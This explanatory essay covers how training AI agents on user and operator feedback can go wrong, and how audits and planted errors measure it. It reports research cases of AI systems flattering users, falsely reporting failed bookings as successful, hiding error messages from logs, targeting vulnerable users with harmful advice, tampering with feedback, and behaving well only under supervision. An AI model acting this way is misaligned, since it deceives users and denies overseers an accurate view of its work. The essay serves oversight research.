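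Users will probably notice when a program fails to start, but they are less likely to notice a missing safeguard, a fault that appears weeks later or a better repair that the agent never proposed. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) looked for such problems in 302,600 AI-written commits from 6,299 GitHub repositories. It traced technical debt, meaning flaws that make code harder to maintain, from the commit that introduced it to the latest version of the project, and concluded that AI coding assistants have hidden maintenance costs. Cursor's persistence measure counts an edit with such a flaw as a success as long as nobody removes the edit.

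### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Users can also like sycophantic responses. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. As well as flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

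An invented example shows how adding a signal can do this. Suppose the main reward gives a candid answer 1 and a flattering one 0.8, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings have a weight of $w$ and the main reward $1-w$, the flattering answer wins when

$$0.8(1-w)+0.9w>(1-w)+0.5w,$$

which means $w>1/3$. Below that weight, the ratings do no visible harm, so a developer could raise their weight several times before the preferred answer suddenly changed.

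OpenAI A/B tested the update on a small number of users before release, and they seemed to like it. Its other evaluations also generally looked good, but none of those it used to decide on a release tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users. The release finished on a Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from monitoring real use, including user feedback, that the update had a problem the A/B test had missed. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version.

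It is uncertain how much the ratings contributed, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI published no test of the ratings alone. OpenAI still considers ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for optimising models for people's well-being, similarly treats sycophancy as a predictable result of rewarding short-term approval.

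Long-term satisfaction is a better target only if users eventually find out what went wrong. OpenAI also said it would block a release over problems such as deception or unreliability even when A/B tests look good, a commitment that does not depend on users finding out.

### Hearts and goodbyes at Meta

Meta has published a more controlled test of training on user feedback, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a reward model to predict whether a user of Meta's chatbot would react to a message with a heart. They combined this reward with separate ones for helpfulness and safety, and compared three versions of the chatbot on live users, with at least a million prompts per version.

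| Weight of the heart reward | Change in heart reactions | Messages containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% | – |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

Users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The most heavily trained version of Meta's chatbot began to say goodbye for no reason, sometimes on every turn. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original, because a question kept the conversation from ending. Composer instead learned to ask more questions, because asking one protected it from a penalty.

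The goodbyes are the most obvious exploit, but they explain little of the 28% increase in hearts. If messages with "bye" remained twice as likely to get a heart, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase hearts by only about 2%. Han and colleagues found that the main change was a more cheerful tone, which many users may sincerely have preferred. The increase was also small in absolute terms, at about 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages, because users put hearts on only about 0.1% of messages.

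The paper's introduction describes helpfulness as maintained, which is hard to reconcile with the 16% drop in the paper's own helpfulness score. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the scores from Meta's heart model had a correlation of 0.95 with the rates at which users later gave hearts, so they were an excellent predictor of what users would like. But the model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to correct refusals.

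Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is high. Under a weighted sum, a large enough gain in hearts can offset a loss of helpfulness, but a minimum helpfulness score prevents this. They expect the minimum to allow a goodbye when a conversation is really ending and to prevent repeated goodbyes, but they leave testing it to future work.

### Failures that the user cannot see

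Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when users cannot check the agent's work. They trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one task, users asked for a booking, but the agent's booking tool returned an error that the users could not see. Users tended to give negative feedback when the agent mentioned the error. The agent learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to talk users out of the trip, or to carry on as if it had never tried to book.

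The researchers then had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the agent from learning to lie that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to steer users away from booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. A rating collected on the day of travel would expose the lie, but a user who cancelled because of the forecast may never find out that the tool failed.

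In another task, the chatbot gave advice on personal problems such as drug use. Only 2% of simulated users rewarded encouragement of harmful behaviour, but the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background and encouraged harmful behaviour only in them, while giving the others appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not change. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the test scores but barely reduced the harmful advice in this task, even when these examples made up 75% of the data. A developer who read 100 randomly chosen conversations would have a 13% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user.

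Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the study does not show how often real people would do so. They argue that even a small minority of such users is enough to teach an agent this behaviour. The booking task rests on a weaker assumption, since any user who cannot see an error might reward a false report of success.

### How agents learn from overridden actions

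When an operator overrides an agent, the effect on training depends on which action the learning rule credits. Suppose the agent chooses a restart, the operator carries out a fix instead, and the incident is solved. If the rule credits the executed action, the agent learns that fixes work. If it credits the agent's choice, the agent learns that choosing a restart turns out well, which is true only while an operator is there to override that choice.

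In 2021, Langlois and Everitt, in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, worked out what several common rules do. *Q-learning* keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total future reward from taking action $a$ in situation $s$. After each step, it moves the estimate for the executed action towards

$$R+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a'),$$

where $R$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ the next situation, and $\gamma$ a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. The maximum assumes that the agent will be free to take the best next action, so the agent learns to act as if nobody will override it.

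A related rule, *Sarsa*, uses the value of one particular next action instead of the maximum. Virtual Sarsa uses the action the agent would choose, so the agent again ignores overrides. Empirical Sarsa uses the action actually executed, so the agent assigns less value to situations where overrides lower the reward and learns to avoid them. *Evolution strategies* compare whole policies by their total reward, so they can adapt to overrides in any way that increases that total.

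To test this, Langlois and Everitt let agents choose between a simulated task and a real one. Doing the task as intended earned a reward of 0 in the simulation and 2 in the real task, and exploiting a flaw in the reward added 1 in both. Before the real task, a supervisor checked what the agent would do in the simulation. If the agent would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor stopped the real task and the agent received −3.

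| Learning rule | Task chosen | Behaviour in simulation | Behaviour in reality | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploits flaw | Tries to exploit flaw, supervisor stops it | −3 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulated | Exploits flaw | Would exploit flaw | 1 |
| Evolution strategies | Real | Works honestly | Exploits flaw | 3 |

Each learning rule gave the same result in all 100 training runs. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa did not maximise the reward, so training does not always raise the expected response when a supervisor can step in. The agent with the highest reward behaved well only where the supervisor was looking. Langlois and Everitt consider the low-scoring Q-learning and virtual Sarsa agents arguably the most preferable, because their behaviour makes the flaw in the reward obvious.

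However, a learning rule that ignores all interference with the agent's actions treats damage the same way as supervision. In other tests, agents could disable an off switch or drink whisky that made their later actions random. Agents trained with Q-learning or virtual Sarsa left the switch alone but drank the whisky, and agents trained with the other two rules did the opposite.

Whichever rule the developer chooses, scoring each override as −1 and crediting that score to the proposal gives the agent a direct reason to avoid overrides, whether or not they improve the outcome. The convergence proofs also cover only small problems with a separate estimate for each action. They require every action to be executed repeatedly in every situation, which can't happen if an operator always blocks a dangerous command.

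### Decoupled approval

An agent's action can also influence the rating it gets. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) proposes removing the incentive to exploit this by asking the supervisor about a different action from the one the agent carries out. In each situation $s$, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It executes one, $a$, and asks for approval of the other, $k$. Training uses the answer to make $k$ more or less likely, not to judge $a$.

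Suppose an agent can write either an honest report that deserves a rating of 1 or a flattering report that deserves 0. The flattering report puts the operator in a good mood, which raises any rating they give afterwards by 5 points.

| Report the agent delivers | Rating if asked about honesty | Rating if asked about flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1 | 0 |
| Flattering | 6 | 5 |

In ordinary training, the operator rates the report that the agent delivered. Honesty scores 1 and flattery scores 5, so training reinforces flattery. With decoupled approval, honesty scores one point higher than flattery in both rows. If the agent starts by choosing each report half the time, honesty averages 3.5 and flattery 2.5.

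The proof follows the same reasoning. Let $\delta(s,k)$ be the true approval of $k$ and $c$ the distortion caused by the executed action. The average training update is

$$E\big[(\delta(s,k)+c)\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big]=E\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big]+E[c]\,E\big[\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big],$$

where $\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)$ is the direction in which to adjust the model to make $k$ more likely. The distortion separates from the rest because the agent drew $a$ and $k$ independently. Its term is zero because the probabilities of all actions add up to one, so these adjustments cancel on average.

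Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collected apples. The distance between two blocks represented its feedback, and the agent could move the blocks.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the executed action | 18% | 13.4 |
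| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback the agent cannot alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Decoupled approval reduced tampering to the level of an agent that had nothing to gain from it. But most of the improvement over standard training came from using approval of single actions, which gives the agent no reason to plan for later tampering. Decoupling further reduced tampering from 18% to 6%. The agent with a tampering detector learned to move the blocks a little at a time, which the detector often missed.

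These results depend on accurate approval, which came from a network trained on the true rewards. A human operator would have to judge the long-term effects of an action that nobody carries out, which is harder than judging a visible result. Decoupling also does not correct biases that operators already have. If operators approve patches more readily than fixes, regardless of what the agent has just done, the agent will still learn to propose patches.

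The proof also assumes that the executed action shifts the ratings of all possible queries equally. Approval fatigue breaks this assumption. Among Anthropic's testers, approval of dangerous commands was about 12 percentage points higher late in a session than early, while approval of harmless commands, already at 97%, could rise by at most 3 points. Harmless commands would still rate higher, so training would still favor them, but more weakly.

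Uesato and colleagues are more concerned about actions that raise only the ratings they themselves receive. Permission prompts prevent some of this because the operator answers before the action runs. But the agent that proposes a patch usually also writes the description in the prompt, and a persuasive description raises approval of that patch only.

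## What logs cannot reveal and which measurements can

Developers often cannot detect the biases in operators' responses from approvals and overrides, however many they study. As with hidden severity, two different situations would produce the same log, and whatever differs between them is then *non-identifiable*.

In the invented server incidents, operators approve 98% of patches and 70% of fixes, although patches solve only 60% of incidents and fixes solve 90%. The same approval rates could occur if operators judged every repair perfectly and patches solved 98% of incidents and fixes 70%. The agent should propose fixes in the first case and patches in the second. Collecting more approval data would not distinguish the two cases, even if the agent proposed repairs at random.

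### A biased user and a rescaled world

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove a general result of this kind. Their user repeatedly chooses among several options and learns from the results which one to prefer. Option $k$ succeeds with probability $\mu_k$, but the user has a fixed perceptual bias. A success registers as a success with probability $u$, and a failure registers as a success with probability $v$. An unbiased user has $u=1$ and $v=0$. To the biased user, option $k$ seems to succeed at the rate

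$$\nu_k = u\mu_k + v(1-\mu_k).$$

The theorem compares this person with an unbiased user in a rescaled world, where option $k$ actually succeeds at rate $\nu_k$. If both start with the same beliefs and choose by the same rule, they are equally likely to make any given sequence of choices.

The proof goes round by round. Before the first choice, neither user has seen any results, so the two users are equally likely to choose any given option $k$. Each then registers a success with probability $\nu_k$. After the same choice and result, they revise their beliefs in the same way, so their next choices have the same probabilities too. The same argument applies to every later round.

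An observer who sees only the choices therefore cannot do better than guess. For any rule that labels users as biased or unbiased, the error rates for these two users add up to 100%. In Biechy and colleagues' simulations, classifiers that saw up to 800 choices per user were right about half the time.

The proof also shows that the two users' perceived results follow the same pattern. An observer who saw every verdict as well as every choice would therefore still need the real results to tell the users apart. A developer with a log of approvals is in this position.

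### When the ranking survives

A bias that is the same for every repair can be harmless. In the earlier server examples, approval was unrelated to whether a particular repair would work. Here we assume that operators can partly tell good repairs from bad ones. The table compares a fixed bias ($u=0.9$, $v=0.2$) with one that depends on friction.

| Repair | Incidents solved | Approved, same bias for both | Approved, bias depends on friction |
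|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 60% | 62% | **98%** |
| Fix | **90%** | **83%** | 70% |

The uniform bias shrinks the difference between the repairs from 30 points to 21 but keeps their order. Since $\nu_k = v+(u-v)\mu_k$, a better repair gets a higher approval rate if $u$ is greater than $v$. The order would reverse only if operators approved bad repairs more often than good ones.

In the last column, operators glance at patches, accepting all the good ones and 95% of the bad ones ($u=1$, $v=0.95$). Fixes take a long time to review, so operators accept only 75% of the good ones and 25% of the bad ones ($u=0.75$, $v=0.25$). Biechy and colleagues use the same $u$ and $v$ for every option, but their proof also works if they differ between options, because each round involves only one option. These operators are therefore indistinguishable from perfect judges in a world where patches are better.

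Outside knowledge can still rule out one of the worlds. For example, engineers may know from experience that patches often fail. Without such knowledge, a developer could assume a limit on the bias and calculate a range of possible values, as with the sensitivity bounds for hidden confounding. However, the log cannot show whether the assumed limit is right.

### Which biases forced failures reveal

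Biechy and colleagues also studied an observer who interferes, making one option fail several times in a row to see whether the user abandons it. An unbiased user soon does, but a user with *confirmation bias* may not, because the more confident they are in an option, the less likely they are to register its failures.

In one set of simulations, this test identified 95% of users correctly after about 16 rounds when the observer also dictated the choices, and after 27 rounds when users chose freely. The same test may not work for a fixed bias:

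| User's bias | Watching choices only | Forcing failures |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, never takes a failure for a success ($v=0$) | Cannot reveal it | Cannot reveal it |
| Fixed, sometimes takes a failure for a success ($v>0$) | Cannot reveal it | Creates a difference, but how easy it is to detect is an open question |
| Confirmation bias | Open question | Reveals it if the user is already confident in the option |

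When $v=0$, the biased and unbiased users both register every forced failure as a failure, so they react identically. An operator has this kind of bias if they reject good fixes for being long but never accept a bad one. To expose the bias, the developer would have to show the operator fixes known to be good, rather than make fixes fail.

Biechy and colleagues consider even 16 forced failures in a row far too disruptive for real use. They want to ban fabricated outcomes and limit tests to low-stakes settings where people have consented. They note that identifying a bias does not correct it.

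### Errors that operators cannot see

Sometimes an operator would judge correctly with the right evidence but never gets it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses agents trained on ratings from people who see only part of what happened. In its main example, an agent installing software can redirect error messages away from the log the person reads.

Suppose an installation works half the time. A working installation is worth 1, a visible failure −1, and a hidden failure −2, because nobody repairs it. Not trying is worth 0. If the log has no message about the installation, the person rating it cannot tell a hidden failure from no attempt. If they give a hidden failure probability $h$, they rate the log at $-2h$.

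| Agent's behaviour | Average rating | True average value |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows errors | 0 | 0 |
| Installs and hides errors | $0.5-h$ | −0.5 |

Training favours hiding errors whenever $h$ is below 0.5, so a trusting operator teaches the agent to conceal its failures. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. A suspicious operator can cause a different problem, *overjustification*, in which the agent performs worse in order to look good. For example, it may fill the log with details nobody wants to read, because the operator would otherwise assume it had done nothing. Lang and colleagues prove that if what people see is fully determined by what happened, an agent that gets the best possible ratings but is not truly the best must show at least one of these faults compared with an agent that is.

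A developer who knew exactly what people believed could correct some of this bias. But a rating of an empty log gives only the average value of the events the person thinks could have produced it, weighted by how likely they think each one is. If a person assigns probability $h=0.4$ to a hidden failure and 0.6 to no attempt, a rating of −0.8 could mean that they value a hidden failure at −2 and no attempt at 0, or a hidden failure at 1 and no attempt at −2. If no other ratings distinguish these two cases, even unlimited feedback cannot, and an agent that learned the second set of values would hide failures on purpose.

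In four small simulations, Lang and colleagues tested a method that accounts for beliefs. The method found the best behaviour in three of them and ordinary training found it in none, though the team attributes one of the three successes to luck.

In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) describe a person's beliefs by a few features that matter to that person, because people do not hold precise beliefs about everything that happens on a computer. In an older experiment, a simulated robot hand hovered in front of a ball, and evaluators who thought it was holding the ball rated it well. A developer who knows what the evaluators believed can count their praise in favour of grasping rather than hovering. Lang and Forré prove that the remaining ambiguity disappears if people's beliefs about the cases they rate are varied enough to cover every possible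 combination of features. They suggest using large AI models to estimate these beliefs but do not test the idea.

Evidence from trained language models is weaker than it first appeared. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), people had three to ten minutes to judge a model's programs or its answers to reading questions. After training on feedback, the model convinced people more often but was no better at the tasks.

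In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later identified serious faults in the experiment. The reward model's input for the reading task did not include the story. In about 86–88% of cases, the model being trained received too little of the story to determine the answer. When they corrected these faults in one version of the task and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. With the newer model but the faults uncorrected, accuracy stayed close to chance.

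The researchers who ran the corrected experiment did not repeat the study with people or retrain the programming model, and they accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead. Wen and colleagues' result is therefore a poor guide to how often ordinary training has this effect. The corrected experiment suggests that judges can reward accuracy when they have access to the evidence, but mostly cannot otherwise.

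### Planting known errors

A developer cannot tell from the log how well operators judge, so it has to measure this separately, for example by planting errors. Many airports project images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags and record how often security staff notice them. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar measure for AI companies: the share of planted flaws that human reviewers and automatic monitors miss.

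Let $d$ be the share of an agent's proposals that are harmful. If operators override a share $s$ of harmful proposals and a share $f$ of harmless ones, their overall override rate is

$$o = sd + f(1-d), \qquad\text{so}\qquad d=\frac{o-f}{s-f}.$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models that grade other models. The correction has the same form as the affine correction for position bias.

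For Claude Code, $o$ is 3% in real use, and Anthropic's planted commands give $s=13.6\%$. The value of $f$ is unknown, and the answer depends heavily on it:

| Harmless proposals overridden ($f$) | Harm if operators catch 13.6% | Harm if operators catch 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1% | Below zero | Below zero |
| 2.9% | 0.9% | 4.8% |
| 2.5% | 4.5% | 20% |

Lowering $f$ from 2.9% to 2.5% multiplies the estimated harm by almost five. The last column uses the catch rate of testers who had answered 50 or more prompts. To estimate $f$ with a typical error of 0.05 percentage points, a developer would need about 110,000 operator responses to proposals known to be harmless. Even then, with a catch rate of 13.6%, the estimated harm would have a typical error of about half a percentage point, which is half the estimate.

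The result is so unstable because $s$ and $f$ are close together. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), which compares ways of correcting AI judges, notes that the typical error grows in proportion to $1/(s-f)$ and reports large errors when $s-f$ was 0.44. For Claude Code's permission prompts, the difference is about 0.11. Better prompts would therefore improve the measurement as well as the review. With the fullest prompt in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the difference was 0.62. If 1% of proposals were harmful, an error of 0.1 percentage points in $f$ would move the estimate by only 0.16 percentage points with that prompt, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code.

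The method also fails if reviewers never object. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automatic checker for agents in commercial use. In one batch, the checker flagged nothing, but people later confirmed 23 defects. Because $o$ was zero, no correction could recover them.

Planting errors can undo the friction bias in the server example, but only if $s$ and $f$ are far enough apart and the developer measures them separately for each kind of repair. For patches, $f=0$ and $s=5\%$, so an override rate of 2% gives the true failure rate, $d = 2/5 = 40\%$. For fixes, $f=25\%$ and $s=75\%$, so an override rate of 30% gives the true rate of $d = 5/50 = 10\%$. If the developer pools the two kinds and uses averages of $f=12.5\%$ and $s=40\%$, the estimated failure rate is below zero for patches and 64% for fixes, so fixes still wrongly appear to fail more often than patches. Planted errors measure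 only $s$, so the developer also needs repairs that someone has already checked and found to be good in order to measure $f$.

Planted errors must look like real ones. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) studied an airport where staff detected 88% of the projected weapons. Professional screeners judged that 34% of the images had a visible flaw or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. If staff caught every weapon in those images, they caught only 82% of the weapons in the realistic ones.

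Planting errors also changes the rates it measures, because of the prevalence effect described earlier. When targets are less rare, people detect a larger share of them, and *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that they also raise more false alarms. A developer who plants many errors for a month will therefore make operators more alert, and the measured rates will not apply once the planting stops. Airports avoid this problem by planting continuously, so their screeners stay more alert and the measured rate describes their normal working conditions.

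Even a perfect estimate of $d$ does not identify which approvals were wrong, and an overall rate can be accurate when many individual labels are not. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), an AI judge made 8 errors in one direction and 16 in the other. These partly cancelled, so its overall rate was off by only four percentage points although 24 labels were wrong. A developer can use a corrected rate to compare kinds of action, but not to make each approval a reliable training example.

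### Waiting for the outcome

Later outcomes can show which approvals were wrong. For example, if an operator approves a patch on Monday and the errors return on Friday, the patch failed. An immediate rating depends on the operator's prediction of what will happen, and the agent can influence that prediction.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a shopping chatbot that could see product features hidden from customers. One version learned from ratings customers gave right after the conversation, and the other from ratings they gave after a simulation had shown whether the purchase met their needs. The simulated result did not depend on what the chatbot had said, so the second version could not improve its rating by raising false hopes. Language models played the customers during training.

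The researchers then had 200 people shop with one version or the other. Participants rated the version they used before and after learning whether the product met their requirement. In the table, utility is −1 for an unsuitable purchase, 0 for no purchase and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product. The regret rate is based on whether buyers returned the product.

| Chatbot learned from | Rating before outcome (1–5) | Rating after outcome (1–5) | Average utility | Regret rate |
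|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings after simulated outcomes | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally before they knew the outcome, so a developer with only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the better one. In one example, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings recommended televisions for their 8K resolution, although none of the televisions had it.

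These results are strong evidence for waiting, but the task was unusually easy to simulate because facts such as whether a television has 8K resolution can be looked up in a table. Nobody can look up whether a server will fail on Friday. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that consequences over many steps will need more elaborate simulations. People who bought nothing received no further information, so a chatbot that talked them out of a good purchase would keep its high rating, like the booking agent that learned to raise doubts about the weather.

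Real outcomes need no simulation, but they arrive late and are often missing. A developer who checks too early can rank the worse option higher. Suppose 10% of fixes and 40% of patches eventually fail, and that all the failures among fixes are visible within two days but only a fifth of those among patches are. On day two, 10% of fixes and 8% of patches have visibly failed, so patches look better. It is therefore safer to record an outcome as unknown until enough time has passed than to count it as a success.

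The developer also has to work out which action caused an outcome. Singh and colleagues record outcomes such as hospital admissions within 90 days, and a patient may see several doctors and change several drugs in that time. They admit that some of their early work linked outcomes to actions in ways that "would not survive a causal-inference review". Similarly, other engineers may deploy several changes to a server between a repair and the next failure.

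Random assignment lets the developer compare repairs without knowing what caused each failure. If the agent chooses between patches and fixes at random, later changes by other people should affect both groups equally. Suppose those changes break 15% of repaired servers, whichever repair they received. The measured success rate falls from 60% to 51% for patches and from 90% to 76.5% for fixes. The gap narrows from 30 points to 25.5, but fixes still correctly rank above patches. The developer still doesn't know whether a given failure came from the patch or from a colleague's change, so individual training examples remain noisy.

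### Random audits

In a random audit, careful reviewers examine a random sample of all the agent's actions, including those that operators approved, overrode or never saw. Because the sample is random, it has no selection bias. The developer can also audit risky actions more often and correct for this with inverse propensity weights.

Audits measure harm much more efficiently than the planted-error correction. If 0.9% of commands are harmful, 1,000 audits would find about nine of them, and the estimated rate would have a typical error of 0.3 percentage points. This is easily precise enough to distinguish 0.9% from 4.5%, and it requires no estimate of $f$. At 20 minutes each, the audits would take about 330 hours.

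Checking only the cases that a monitor has flagged takes less work and can find serious problems, but it cannot show how much harm the monitor misses, because reviewers never see the unflagged cases. Pistillo and colleagues report that monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of internal agents' work each week, and that people review about 50 of them.

A developer can also combine a few audits with many cheap labels. *Prediction-powered inference* starts from the average of the cheap labels and subtracts their average error in the audited sample:

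$$\hat\theta = \text{average cheap label} - \text{average of (cheap label} - \text{audited label)}.$$

Suppose operators approve 98% of 10,000 patches. Auditors check a separate random sample of 200 patches and find that the approval rate is 38 points higher than the success rate, so the estimated success rate for all patches is 60%. Operators approve 70% of fixes, but there the approval rate is 20 points lower than the success rate, so the estimate is 90%. The estimates correctly rank fixes above patches, even though most of the labels come from biased operators. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that this kind of estimate is unbiased, however inaccurate the labels being corrected are, provided that the audited cases represent the rest and the audited labels are correct.

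Poor labels still make the estimate less precise. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes a refinement, PPI++, that gives the less reliable labels only as much weight as helps reduce random error. The next table uses 200 audits and 10,000 other records for each kind of repair. The last row replaces the operators with a hypothetical AI judge that correctly judges 90% of good repairs and 90% of bad ones.

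| Method | Typical error for patches | Typical error for fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Audits alone | 3.5 points | 2.1 points |
| Audits and operators' responses, basic method | 3.4 points | 3.3 points |
| Audits and operators' responses, PPI++ | 3.4 points | 2.0 points |
| Audits and AI judge, PPI++ | 2.1 points | 1.7 points |

The operators' 10,000 responses add almost nothing to the 200 audits. With the basic method, they make the estimate for fixes worse because operators so often reject good fixes. With the AI judge's labels, 200 audits of patches are as precise as about 520 without them. *Causal Judge Evaluation* found that reliable labels cost about 16 times as much as an AI judge's scores, so using the judge can save considerable money. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adapts the method to search rankings and tests it on a public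 benchmark and in a live A/B test.

The audited cases have to resemble the ones the developer wants to know about. An audit of last month's simple incidents would give the wrong correction for this month's outages. Tests with planted errors are less sensitive to changes in the proportions of good and bad cases, because the formula for $d$ works whatever those proportions are in the test. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, the Rogan–Gladen correction stayed almost unbiased when the proportions changed, while the paper's own method was off by up to 14 percentage points. But that correction still assumes that operators catch real errors as often as planted ones. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) points out that collecting more test cases narrows the margin of error but does not make such an assumption true.

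Auditors also make mistakes. An auditor who sees the operator's verdict may agree with it, so the audit form should hide it. An auditor who inspects a server on the day of the repair may miss the same memory leak that the operator missed. If auditors recognised every failed fix but only a fifth of failed patches, they would judge 92% of patches and 90% of fixes successful, and a larger audit would only make the developer more certain of the wrong ranking.

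Lang and colleagues suggest combining many cheap ratings based on partial evidence with a few expensive ones based on everything that happened. For a server, this would mean giving some auditors the full system records and asking them to look again after a week. The developer could also plant errors among the audited cases to measure how many the auditors miss, but it can only plant kinds of error that somebody already knows how to recognise.
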